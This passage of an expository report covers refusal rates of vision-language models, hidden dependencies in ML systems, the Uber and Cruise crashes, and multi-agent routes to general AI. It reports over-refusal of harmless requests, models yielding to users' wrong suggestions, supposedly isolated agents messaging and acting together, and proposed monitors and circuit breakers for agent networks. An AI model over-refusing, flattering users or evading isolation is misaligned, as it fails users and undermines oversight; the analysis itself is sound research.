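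*MMAligner*'s own method trains the model to move harmful inputs just past the refusal threshold and leave harmless ones where they are. With 200 training pairs, the four models refused an average of 99.8% of harmful requests with images, and their MMBench scores fell by about 1.1%. These are the developers' own figures, and MMBench's ordinary image questions would hardly reveal whether a model now refuses harmless requests on sensitive topics. The paper also tested a repair confined to the interface, training only the connector on the same 200 pairs. This raised refusals less, to 71%, and lowered MMBench scores more, by about 10%.

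*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports limited and inconsistent gains from written safety instructions, which take fewer resources than any training. With one such instruction, Qwen3-VL refused up to 43.7% of harmless requests.

The photographer on the track needs a warning as well as camera settings, so more refusals would not solve the problem that SIUO tests. In *Guarding with Judgment*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a separate guard module on 20,126 labelled requests and answers to choose between four actions: allow the answer, add a warning, ask for more information or refuse. It scored 52.7 out of 100 at judging whether an image and a request are risky in combination, on a measure that penalises both missed risks and false alarms. The model it was built from scored 6.0, so training helped, but the module still made many mistakes.

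### Models trained on several kinds of input from the start

The available evidence does not show that training a model on text and images together from the start avoids the problem, as it should if attaching vision late were the only cause. Google describes its Gemini models as multimodal from the start, yet Gemini 3 Flash's refusal rate for harmful requests was 22 points lower when they came with an image. That is the smallest drop in the table, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute its small size to joint training.

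*A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested Janus-Pro-7B, a model that both interprets and generates images. The model gave harmful answers to between 36% and 98% of requests about illegal activity, depending on the type of image, compared with 23% to 79% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. This is weak evidence about joint training, because Janus-Pro's developers also started from an existing language model.

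Joint training on ordinary data alone does not teach a model what to refuse. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), developers of jointly trained models still add safety behaviour later, by training them on examples of better and worse answers. How well refusals extend to images may depend more on whether those examples include images than on when the model first learned to process images. Testing this would require training two models on the same data, one jointly and one with vision attached later, and giving both the same safety training.

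## What deployed software and accident investigations show

In the experiments described so far, researchers changed one part of a system and kept the rest fixed. Nobody has that control over software in daily use, because several teams change different parts at once, often without knowing who depends on those parts. Outsiders learn what happened only if a company publishes its code or an investigator reconstructs an accident.

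### Dependencies that nobody wrote down

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes what goes wrong when companies maintain learned models for years. *Technical debt* is the extra work programmers face later when they choose a quick solution now. Learned models add a hidden kind of debt, because the problems lie in how models and data depend on each other and are not visible in any single piece of code.

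The engineers' general rule is "changing anything changes everything". A learned model weighs its inputs against one another, so a change in one input can make the weights of all the others wrong. The rule also applies to settings such as confidence thresholds. The same problem arises when several models are used side by side. Suppose three detectors vote on whether each of 100 frames shows a truck. Each is wrong on ten frames, and no two are wrong on the same frame, so the majority is always right. Engineers then replace the third detector with a better one that is wrong on only five frames, all of which the first detector also gets wrong. The majority is now wrong on those five frames, which is another non-monotonic error.

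A *correction cascade* begins when a team needs slightly different output from an existing model and trains a second model to adjust it. Suppose 100 trucks cross a bridge, 40 of them carrying containers. The detector detects all 40 container trucks but only 40 of the other 60, so its count is 80. To count container trucks, the port trains a small model that learns to halve the detector's figure and correctly gives 40. The customs office then trains a third model, which estimates refrigerated containers as a quarter of the port's figure, or 10.

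Later, the detector's makers fix it so that it catches the trucks it had missed, and its count rises to 100. The port now reports 50 container trucks and the customs office reports 12.5 refrigerated ones, although the traffic has not changed. The makers cannot release their improvement without harming the other two teams. Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock" and suggest either training the original model to make such distinctions itself or building a separate model.

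The detector's makers could warn the port, but they cannot warn an *undeclared consumer*, a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the model's makers. If the detector writes its counts to a shared file, the office that plans road repairs may start using that file too. After the upgrade, the office's estimate of wear on the bridge jumps by a quarter, and nobody there knows why. A company can prevent this by requiring every user to register for access. It can also keep the old version of the output available, but that version gradually goes out of date.

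Sculley and colleagues write from experience and give only generic examples of these problems, so how often the problems occurred at Google is unknown. The largest loss they mention, $465 million in 45 minutes at the trading firm Knight Capital, apparently came from obsolete experimental code, not a chain of learned models.

### How Apollo connects its models

The Chinese company Baidu publishes the code of its driving system, Apollo, so outsiders can trace such dependencies. In *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020) followed the data through version 5.0. They found 28 learned models in about 620,000 lines of code. The models handle traffic lights, lanes and obstacles, and predict the paths of cars and people.

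Some of Apollo's models run in sequence. One draws boxes around the traffic lights in a camera image, and another then determines their colour. Apollo has three colour models and picks one according to the shape of the light. It also uses the detected lanes to calibrate the camera, and uses the calibration to adjust the output of a separate obstacle model, so a mistake about a lane could shift the estimated position of a pedestrian. Sometimes several outputs feed one model. To predict where a nearby car will go, Apollo combines the car's recent movements with the lane lines.

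Apollo also uses an object's type to choose a prediction model, since it has different ones for vehicles and pedestrians. If the perception module labels a pedestrian as a vehicle, Apollo will use the wrong model to predict her path. Apollo also ranks objects by importance and makes no prediction for those it classes as ignorable.

There is a lot of hand-written code between the models, much of which compensates for their mistakes. Apollo records a traffic light's colour as unknown if no colour reaches a probability of 0.5. A tracker can then fill in the colour from a moment earlier. It also applies rules, such as that a yellow light does not turn green next. Using the earlier colour helps when a truck briefly blocks the view, but if the light changes during that time, the tracker's answer could be out of date for a moment, even though both the colour model and the tracker worked as designed.

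Apollo's modules otherwise seem independent, but several share a detailed road map. The system looks for traffic lights where the map shows them, and it uses the map to remove buildings from the data collected by its *lidar*, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Peng and colleagues warn that an outdated map may be a single point of failure. Several modules could then make related mistakes at the same time, as INDRA's readers did.

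Baidu's automated tests executed only 21.5% of Apollo's lines of code and 13.3% of its branches, the alternative routes through the code. Coverage was considerably higher for perception than for prediction, because the developers put extra effort into the module whose output the others use. Peng and colleagues mapped the connections between modules but did not introduce faults to see how far they spread, so their study identifies where errors could pass between modules without measuring how often they do.

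### Counting interactions in Rasa

*Understanding the Complexity and Its Impact on Testing in ML-Enabled Systems* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a similar study of a dialogue system, did count the connections. It examined version 3.0 of Rasa, an open-source program that companies including Airbus and Adobe use to build chatbots. This version has 15 components with learned models and 14 with hand-written rules, and a company selects the ones it wants in a configuration file. If a customer asks for a moderately priced restaurant, one component splits the sentence into words and another turns them into vectors. Others identify the type of request, pick out the price and choose the chatbot's next action.

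The researchers found 43 patterns of interaction, which produce 230 combinations of specific components. They checked 199 of these combinations against Rasa's own tests. Most of the others involved components that only share code or cannot run together.

| How the components interact | Combinations | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| One uses another's data | 95 | 17 |
| One checks whether another's output is reliable | 50 | 0 |
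| Several do the same kind of task together | 18 | 3 |
| One selects from several outputs | 18 | 0 |
| A fixed order decides whose output counts | 7 | 4 |
| A rule limits which may run together | 7 | 5 |
| One corrects another's output | 4 | 1 |

Rasa's tests execute 93.2% of its statements but cover only 30 of the 199 combinations, or 15%. Programmers often use the percentage of statements executed to judge how well they have tested their software, but it shows little about how the components work together. The tests missed every combination in which one component checks another's reliability. One such component makes the chatbot give a safe reply when its interpretation of the customer's message is uncertain, so a fault in that component could disable the protection against other faults.

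Cao and colleagues generated the combinations by pairing all components that fit together, but any one chatbot uses only a few of them. The 15% is therefore not the share of interactions that real chatbots use, and some of the untested combinations may be rare in practice.

They also found that Rasa's documentation is incomplete. A component called RegexFeaturizer, which marks words that match a given pattern, supplies data to CRFEntityExtractor, which picks out details such as prices. A developer can learn this only from the source code, and might remove the first component without realising that the second depends on it. The researchers offer this case as an example, so it doesn't show how common undocumented interactions are.

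### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used a replay of the recorded data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The account below follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

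The car had radar, lidar and cameras. Its perception module labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or other. The prediction module then estimated the object's path from its *tracking history* (its earlier positions) and a goal that depended on the label. For example, the goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the system treated them as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the prediction module stopped using the object's earlier positions.

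| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
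| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system declares an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a warning sounds and the system plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

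The perception and prediction modules each had a fault. The perception module detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her as a pedestrian. The prediction module assigned no goal to people crossing a road away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her movement, but only if the perception module had consistently labelled her as a pedestrian.

The loss of her tracking history was a fault in how the two modules worked together. The positions that the sensors had already measured were still useful evidence of where she was going, even though the label was uncertain, but the rule discarded them when the label changed. One position is not enough to show that somebody is walking, so the system treated her as stationary after most changes of label.

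Keeping the history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had stayed the same long enough for the system to use past positions, but its prediction was still wrong. The system assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow the lane, and this assumption seems to have outweighed the few positions available.

### Why the car did not brake

The system predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration of gravity, or a change in braking of more than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, it held back braking for one second to check the danger and give the operator a chance to take over. Uber had introduced this pause because false alarms could make the car brake violently. But the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. If hard braking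 could no longer prevent a collision after the pause, the system only sounded a warning and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

The recorded speeds give a rough estimate of the pause's effect. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the system declared an emergency. If the car had braked at once within the system's limits, it would have reached that point at about 30 to 35 mph, because under the second limit full braking took over a second to build up. With full braking from the start, it would have arrived at about 17 mph and nearly half a second later, which might have given the woman time to get clear. Before the pause, the system had already taken 4.4 seconds to predict a collision after detecting her, a far longer delay.

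The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two reasons. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies, so they could misinterpret each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for what to do if both systems ordered it to brake. Uber avoided this feature interaction by turning Volvo's system off, but did not give its own system all of the same abilities. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority, so that both systems could run together.

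Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors. In a physical test, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, drove the same model of car towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

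Uber also ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version of its own software. According to the company, this version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started to brake more than four seconds before it. In this version, Uber had changed the prediction module to keep the tracking history, added a goal for people crossing away from a crosswalk, removed the pause, and made other changes, so the test does not show which of them would have been enough. To separate their effects, Uber could have repaired one module at a time, as Nushi and colleagues did with the captioning system.

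### Uber's reliance on the operator

Uber relied on the operator to handle whatever its software could not. But she was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

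About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. People monitor automation less carefully as its failures become rarer, and the NTSB concluded that Uber did not adequately account for this.

Uber had also known about the danger. It trained operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators reported encountering them occasionally. But the designers of the prediction module gave it no goal for such people. Uber in effect left this case to the operator, but the software did not alert her when she needed to act.

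### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi also hit her, stopped, and then moved forward with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash from their findings, notes that the published technical report contains redactions. The main technical findings are still public.

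Unlike Uber's system, the taxi's perception module worked well before the impact. It correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The taxi's errors began when she fell. Carrier Management (2024) lists three that led it to drive on: it failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the taxi had hit her, and miscalculated its own position.

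When a Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged a pedestrian, most of her body was outside the lidar's field of view. One camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the taxi's final stop, and the system briefly detected them. But it neither classified nor tracked her, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Exponent found no problems with the sensors, so the fault was in how the software processed their data.

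The system also classified the frontal collision as a side collision, for which its planned response was to pull over to the kerb. The taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the system did not detect this. The taxi moved forward about 6 metres at 12.4 km/h, dragging the woman. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* reports that the taxi could have made an emergency stop where it was.

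Pulling over normally reduces risk, because a car stopped in the middle of a road may cause another crash, but not when someone is in front of the car or underneath it. After a typical side collision, the other party is beside the car and moving forward may be safe, whereas any movement after a frontal collision with a pedestrian may injure the person further. The planning module received the wrong collision type and chose a manoeuvre that suited that type.

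Better classification of collisions would therefore have helped, but so would a different rule for how the modules work together. The system had tracked a pedestrian in front of the taxi, lost her, and then registered an impact. Together, these facts suggest that she might be under the taxi, even if the type of collision is uncertain. The taxi nevertheless pulled over without establishing where she was. A unified design could require the system, after a collision, to account for every person it recently tracked nearby before the car moves again. The published findings do not show whether the interface omitted her last known position or the planning module received it but failed to use it.

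The best-documented organisational fault came after the crash. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the taxi had stopped after hitting the woman, and did not mention that it had dragged her. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits for driverless cars, partly for this reason, according to Cruise. The omission could have delayed the discovery of a fault that other taxis in the fleet might share, though it did not cause the woman's injuries.

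The evidence about Cruise as an organisation is weaker than the evidence about Uber. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report contains almost nothing about Cruise's dealings with GM. The Tempe investigation also depended on data and simulations from the companies involved, but an independent federal agency ran it and published its reasoning.

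### Failure rates and comparisons between designs

Neither crash shows how often such interactions cause harm. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times by the time of the crash. If these trips were a random sample with unchanged software, one death would be compatible with a true rate between about one in 9,000 trips and one in two million (a 95% interval). But the sample is not random, because people examine this route only after somebody died there, so even this wide range probably overstates the risk.

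Uber listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in which its test cars were driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car hit something in only two. Accident records like these cannot show how often a changed label spoils a prediction, because the error may not lead to a crash if, for example, the pedestrian waits or the operator brakes. To calculate that rate, investigators would need to examine every encounter with a pedestrian, including those that ended harmlessly.

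The crashes also do not allow a fair comparison with other designs. Volvo's braking system did better than Uber's in the simulation, but only on variations of a crash in which Uber's system was known to have failed. The simulation did not measure how often Volvo's system brakes unnecessarily, the problem Uber's pause was meant to reduce. The two crashes also do not show whether a driving system trained end to end would be safer. Such a system might have no labels that could erase a tracking history, but it could lose track of a pedestrian in another way.

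Engineers can still test these mechanisms. They could take recordings of people crossing roads, change the labels at random moments, run the altered recordings through the prediction module, and measure how far the predicted paths move. For the Cruise fault, they could simulate collisions in which a pedestrian disappears from the sensors' view just before impact, vary the reported collision type, and count how often the car drives on. Running the same tests on two designs would allow a comparison that the crashes do not, at least for these faults.

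## Groups of AI agents and the argument about general ability

In the Uber and Cruise cars, engineers fixed in advance which module passed data to which. Newer systems often leave some of these choices to *agents*. An agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes an action such as a web search, reads the result and decides what to do next. It can hand part of its task to another agent, so agents can form a pipeline that no engineer planned. Researchers disagree about whether a group of agents could have general ability if none of its members has it.

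### The patchwork hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. Most safety methods assume that AGI will arrive as a single system. The paper, from Google DeepMind, argues that it may first appear as a *patchwork*, a network of agents with complementary skills in which no single agent is general.

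The argument starts from the uneven skills of existing models, which may solve a PhD-level problem and then make a trivial mistake on an easier one. Agents also differ in their tools and in the software that guides them, so they have different weaknesses. A network that sends each task to the agent that does it best could have fewer gaps than any one agent. It could also save money, since a company has little reason to pay for the most capable model when a cheaper specialist is good enough.

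They illustrate this with a financial report. Agent A receives the request and divides up the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, and agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A combines the results into an analysis that no agent in the group could produce alone.

This is emergent behaviour in the same sense as GAIA's deduction about the troops, but it depends on how the tools are divided among the agents. If agent A could search, read filings and run code, it might not need the others. To show that the group adds more than tools, testers would have to compare it with a single agent that has all the tools and the same computing budget. Producing one kind of report also falls far short of general ability. For that, Tomašev and colleagues require the network to routinely solve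 tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide range of fields.

Agents can only combine their skills if they can find and understand one another. Tomašev and colleagues therefore consider shared protocols as important as the agents' own skills. They name the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents exchange tasks. Connecting ten agents directly to one another could take 45 separate interfaces, but with a shared standard each agent needs only one. However, a shared message format does not define what the messages mean. If agent C extracts quarterly revenue and agent D treats it as annual, the trend will be wrong even if every message follows the protocol. Preventing this requires a unified design, or at least an agreed definition of "revenue".

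The hypothesis also requires cheap coordination. Suppose a general model does a task for $3 and a specialist does it for $1. Delegating saves money only if finding the specialist, explaining the task and checking the result costs less than $2. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse while these costs are high, which would delay any general ability. If standards bring the costs close to zero, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

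General ability might then emerge gradually, or suddenly after someone introduces a better program for distributing tasks. It could also go unnoticed, because evaluators test individual models and no individual model would have changed.

### Safeguards for a network of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: rules for the market in which agents trade services, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and outside regulation. The market would have only controlled links to the internet, financial systems and infrastructure. Each agent would have a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner and would pay a deposit before taking on high-risk work. Circuit breakers would automatically slow or stop trading if activity rose suspiciously fast.

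Some rules address harm that no single agent intends. For example, agents that fill a shared database with near-duplicates make searches slower and less accurate for everyone. An agent would therefore pay a high fee to submit text that is 95% redundant and a low fee to submit new, verifiable information.

These proposals are untested. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the network is useful only if it can affect the outside world, but that every channel allowing this could also let harm out. People could approve important actions, but a busy network might produce more requests than they can review. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages and acted together. This finding concerns multiple agents rather than perception modules.

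The four layers help most if they fail in different cases, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Shared failures are a particular risk where AI judges check agents' work, because a judge and an agent built on the same model may miss the same errors.

### Drexler's case for bounded services

Drexler (2019) had earlier argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that broad ability does not require one unified agent. He was responding to the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals, and he proposed a collection of services instead. Sotala (2020) defines such a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Even superhuman translation qualifies, because the job ends when the translation is finished, though it may require detailed knowledge of history and engineering.

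Drexler reasons that people want AI for what it can do, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. A general system must also be able to take on new tasks, but AI systems can develop new services by defining the task, designing a solution, testing it and improving it in use. A collection of services that includes this development service can keep extending its range. Drexler calls such a collection *comprehensive AI services* and counts it as general intelligence, even though no part of it has general goals.

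He thinks this arrangement is safer because developers can test components separately, restrict the information each one receives and keep a tested version unchanged. They can also have one system propose a plan and independent systems look for flaws in it. A self-modifying agent allows fewer of these controls because it is both the developer and the product. The benefit of separate testing is limited, however, because a component can pass its own test and still make the whole system worse, as the experiments on replacing modules showed.

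One objection is that companies will build unified agents anyway, because they could do things that services cannot. Drexler replies that a "comprehensive" set of services covers everything a "general" agent can do. If users want one assistant for everything, coordinating the other services behind a single interface is one more service. This answers the objection partly by definition, and leaves open whether a collection of services would work as well as a unified agent or cost less, which is what a company would want to know.

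Another objection is that AI systems that improve AI will almost inevitably become self-improving agents. Drexler answers that improving AI is research and development, which separate tools can automate step by step. One system may design a network and another test it, without either modifying itself.

He concedes more on misuse, accepting that advanced services would make it easier to build a dangerous agent. He expects somebody to build a unified AGI unless others actively prevent it, but hopes that people would by then have powerful services to help them monitor and control it. He also accepts that interacting services might together behave like an agent with harmful aims, and calls for further study of how to avoid this. Tomašev and colleagues make that possibility their main concern, because a general system that emerged unintentionally would have no safeguards designed for it.

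### The case for a single model

In 2019 Drexler argued that building general ability into one agent would add complexity for no clear benefit. Developers have since built much of that ability into single models. One language model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions, and a single model can now answer questions about video that once required a detector, a motion predictor and a question parser. A specialised model's advantage may therefore last only until a general model learns its task. On this view, combining models is a temporary way to make up for their weaknesses, and a single model will become general before any group of agents does.

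A single model also has the advantage of keeping its instructions, findings and earlier reasoning in one record, whereas agents in a group must compress their information into messages. An agent that summarises a 200-page filing has to predict which details the next agent will need and may omit some of them, as the truck detector's daily totals omitted the hour of each crossing. Training can adjust the whole of a single model to improve the final result, but separately owned agents are not trained together in this way.

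No matter how capable a model becomes, it cannot learn everything it needs through training. It needs an interface to get this morning's camera footage, a company's private accounts or permission to make a payment. Running several copies of a model can also save time, since ten copies can read ten filings at once instead of one after another. These are good reasons to use tools and multiple copies, but neither requires a network of different specialists.

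### The missing coordination layer

Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, takes a position between these views. He regards language models as necessary stores of patterns but thinks they lack a layer to control them. This layer would have four levels. The lowest selects the patterns relevant to a task, and the next checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. The third records commitments and contradictions, and the fourth coordinates agents and decides when to answer, revise or refuse.

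One of his demonstrations uses two examples in which the minus sign means plus: 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7. When he then asked for 8 − 3, every leading model he tested answered 11. The models could already add and subtract, and the examples determined which operation they used. Chang describes this with a score for each possible rule,

S = ρ − d − γ log k,

where ρ is how strongly the examples support the rule, d is how unstable the answer is under small changes to the input, k is the number of examples and γ sets their cost. The model follows the rule with the highest score. Since ρ eventually levels off while log k keeps growing, adding too many examples can make the model return to ordinary subtraction.

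The demonstration shows that the input can redirect a model without changing its weights, but not that the control has to come from a separate layer, since a model might learn to select and check its own patterns. Chang argues that training on written reasoning has not achieved this. As evidence, he reports that more capable models in the GPT-5 line accepted users' wrong suggestions more often, with a rate of 11.4% for GPT-5.1. This is a fair criticism of those models, but weaker evidence about what training can achieve in general. A direct test would train one copy of a model to check its own answers, attach an external checker to another copy, and compare the two with the same computing budget.

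### Groups of agents that are already general

Groups of agents might also matter after a single model has become general. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider how AI might advance from human-level ability to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they describe as exceeding the abilities of large human organisations. Their four routes are larger models, new methods, AI that improves AI, and organised groups of agents. Even if each model stopped improving near human level, a large enough organisation of them might continue to advance.

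They expect AI organisations to have some advantages over human ones. Agents can exchange information very quickly, and copies of one model can share the same goals. A chief executive could in effect speak to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of managers.

Human groups gain from parallel work and from specialisation. Genewein and colleagues write that specialisation among today's AI agents is often superficial, because the "specialists" are one general model with different instructions. The efficiency gains therefore often come from parallel work. They leave open whether a group of near-identical agents can achieve more than these gains. Superficial specialisation matters for the patchwork hypothesis because the hypothesis depends on agents having different abilities.

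### Groups and single agents on the same tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of group, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. In an *independent* group, agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a *centralised* group, one agent assigns the work and checks the results. In a *decentralised* group, agents discuss the task with one another. A *hybrid* group has both a coordinator and direct discussion. One model was unavailable for two of the task sets, which left 260 configurations. Single agents and groups had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

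The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the models.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent group | Centralised group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 |
| Office work | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8 | about 21 | 31.9 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |
| Repairing software | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
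| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |

Decentralised groups did slightly better than single agents at office work (66.4%) and web searches (34.7%). Compared with a single agent, results ranged from an 80.8% gain for centralised groups in finance to a 70% loss for independent groups in Minecraft. The average change over all tasks and group types was −0.3%, but this depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Leaving out finance lowers it to about −15% if every combination of task and group type counts equally.

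The financial tasks are easy to divide among agents. One agent can study regulatory news while others read company filings or assess operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, most steps depend on each other. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting was needed.

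Groups also used much of their budget on coordination. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised group 27.7 and a hybrid group 44.3. With the reported budget of about 4,800 tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, the single agent had roughly 670 tokens per turn, the centralised group 170 and the hybrid group 110. An equal budget allows a fair comparison of efficiency, but it does not show what a group could achieve with more computing.

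The result for finance resembles the example from Tomašev and colleagues, but it only partly supports their hypothesis. The agents in a group were normally copies of one model with different roles, so the gain came from dividing the work, not from combining different abilities. The single agent could also solve about a third of the tasks, so the group mainly made an existing ability more reliable. A stricter test would use only tasks that a single agent still fails after many attempts and count how many the group solves.

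Kim and colleagues also tried 13 mixed teams on the web tasks. Centralised mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model. Decentralised ones scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model in each team. But the mixed teams combined general models of differing strength or from different companies, not specialists with complementary skills, so the patchwork hypothesis still lacks a direct test.

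### Whether better models need groups less

According to Kim and colleagues, adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. For the software and command-line tasks, this rule held in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set. If it holds generally, groups will lose their advantage on any given task as models improve, which supports the case for a single model. Developers may then use groups for harder tasks.

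The statistical support for the rule is weaker than the paper suggests. The regression term for whether a high single-agent score reduces the benefit of more agents is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same task set. The single-agent score itself remains significant, but this shows only that tasks easier for one agent are also easier for a group. The rule also has an exception in office work, where decentralised groups improved on single agents that already solved 62.9% of the tasks.

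Their full regression picked the best arrangement in 87% of the configurations held back for testing, against 20% for a random choice. It was less reliable at predicting success rates on an unfamiliar kind of task. Measures of how the agents coordinated added little. A simpler version with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in held-out results, compared with 37.3% for the full version.

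### How far groups multiply errors

The paper's error amplification figures estimate how much extra computing work results from failures of coordination. They are 17.2 for independent groups, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. They do not mean that independent groups gave 17 times as many wrong answers as single agents, which would be impossible because single agents already failed more than half of the tasks.

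Kim and colleagues put the ratio for failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent groups failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. The amplification factor by itself also had no significant effect on success in the regression. These figures are therefore poor grounds for predicting that a network of agents will collapse because of its own mistakes.

Groups whose members or coordinator checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent groups made 4.6% more. More elaborate checking also led to failures such as misread messages or conflicting assignments. These occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised groups and 12.4% in hybrid groups, which had the most complicated rules.

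Adding agents increases total token use and can reduce performance. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents building web applications, although the total kept rising. Low token use does not guarantee good work, and both experiments used far fewer agents than the networks Tomašev and colleagues have in mind.

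### Why groups of agents fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied failures instead of comparing scores. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), they collected 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent systems and identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories. These are system design, which includes the tasks and roles given to each agent; misalignment between agents, for example when one ignores another's information; and poor checking of the result.

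The share of failures in the design category is a doubtful measure of how many failures better design would prevent. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same scheme, attributes 32.3% of failures to misalignment, leaving about two thirds for design and checking together. The design category includes agents that disobey explicit instructions, which account for 11.8% in the same breakdown. Either a clearer instruction or a model that follows instructions better might prevent such a failure.

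Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all the failures, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an earlier version of the study, with five systems and 150 tasks, in which clearer roles and better coordination were not enough by themselves either.

Some failures are interface faults. *MASLab* (2025) analysed the AgentVerse system running on a 14-billion-parameter model. On a set of mathematics problems, 57% of its failures occurred because a model wrote its output in the wrong format and the system produced no final answer. The agents' mathematics may have been correct in some of these cases. A newer model would probably follow the format more often, so this share could change a good deal even with the same design.

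Work from 2026 does more to extend the failure categories of Cemri and colleagues than to repeat the original count. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared ways of organising agents that estimate probabilities. In one case, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, a pipeline gave a confident probability although no later agent had checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. Both cases fit the existing categories, but a third, in which the agents settled on a midpoint, did not fit cleanly. Individual cases like these show ways a group can fail but cannot be used to estimate how often groups fail.

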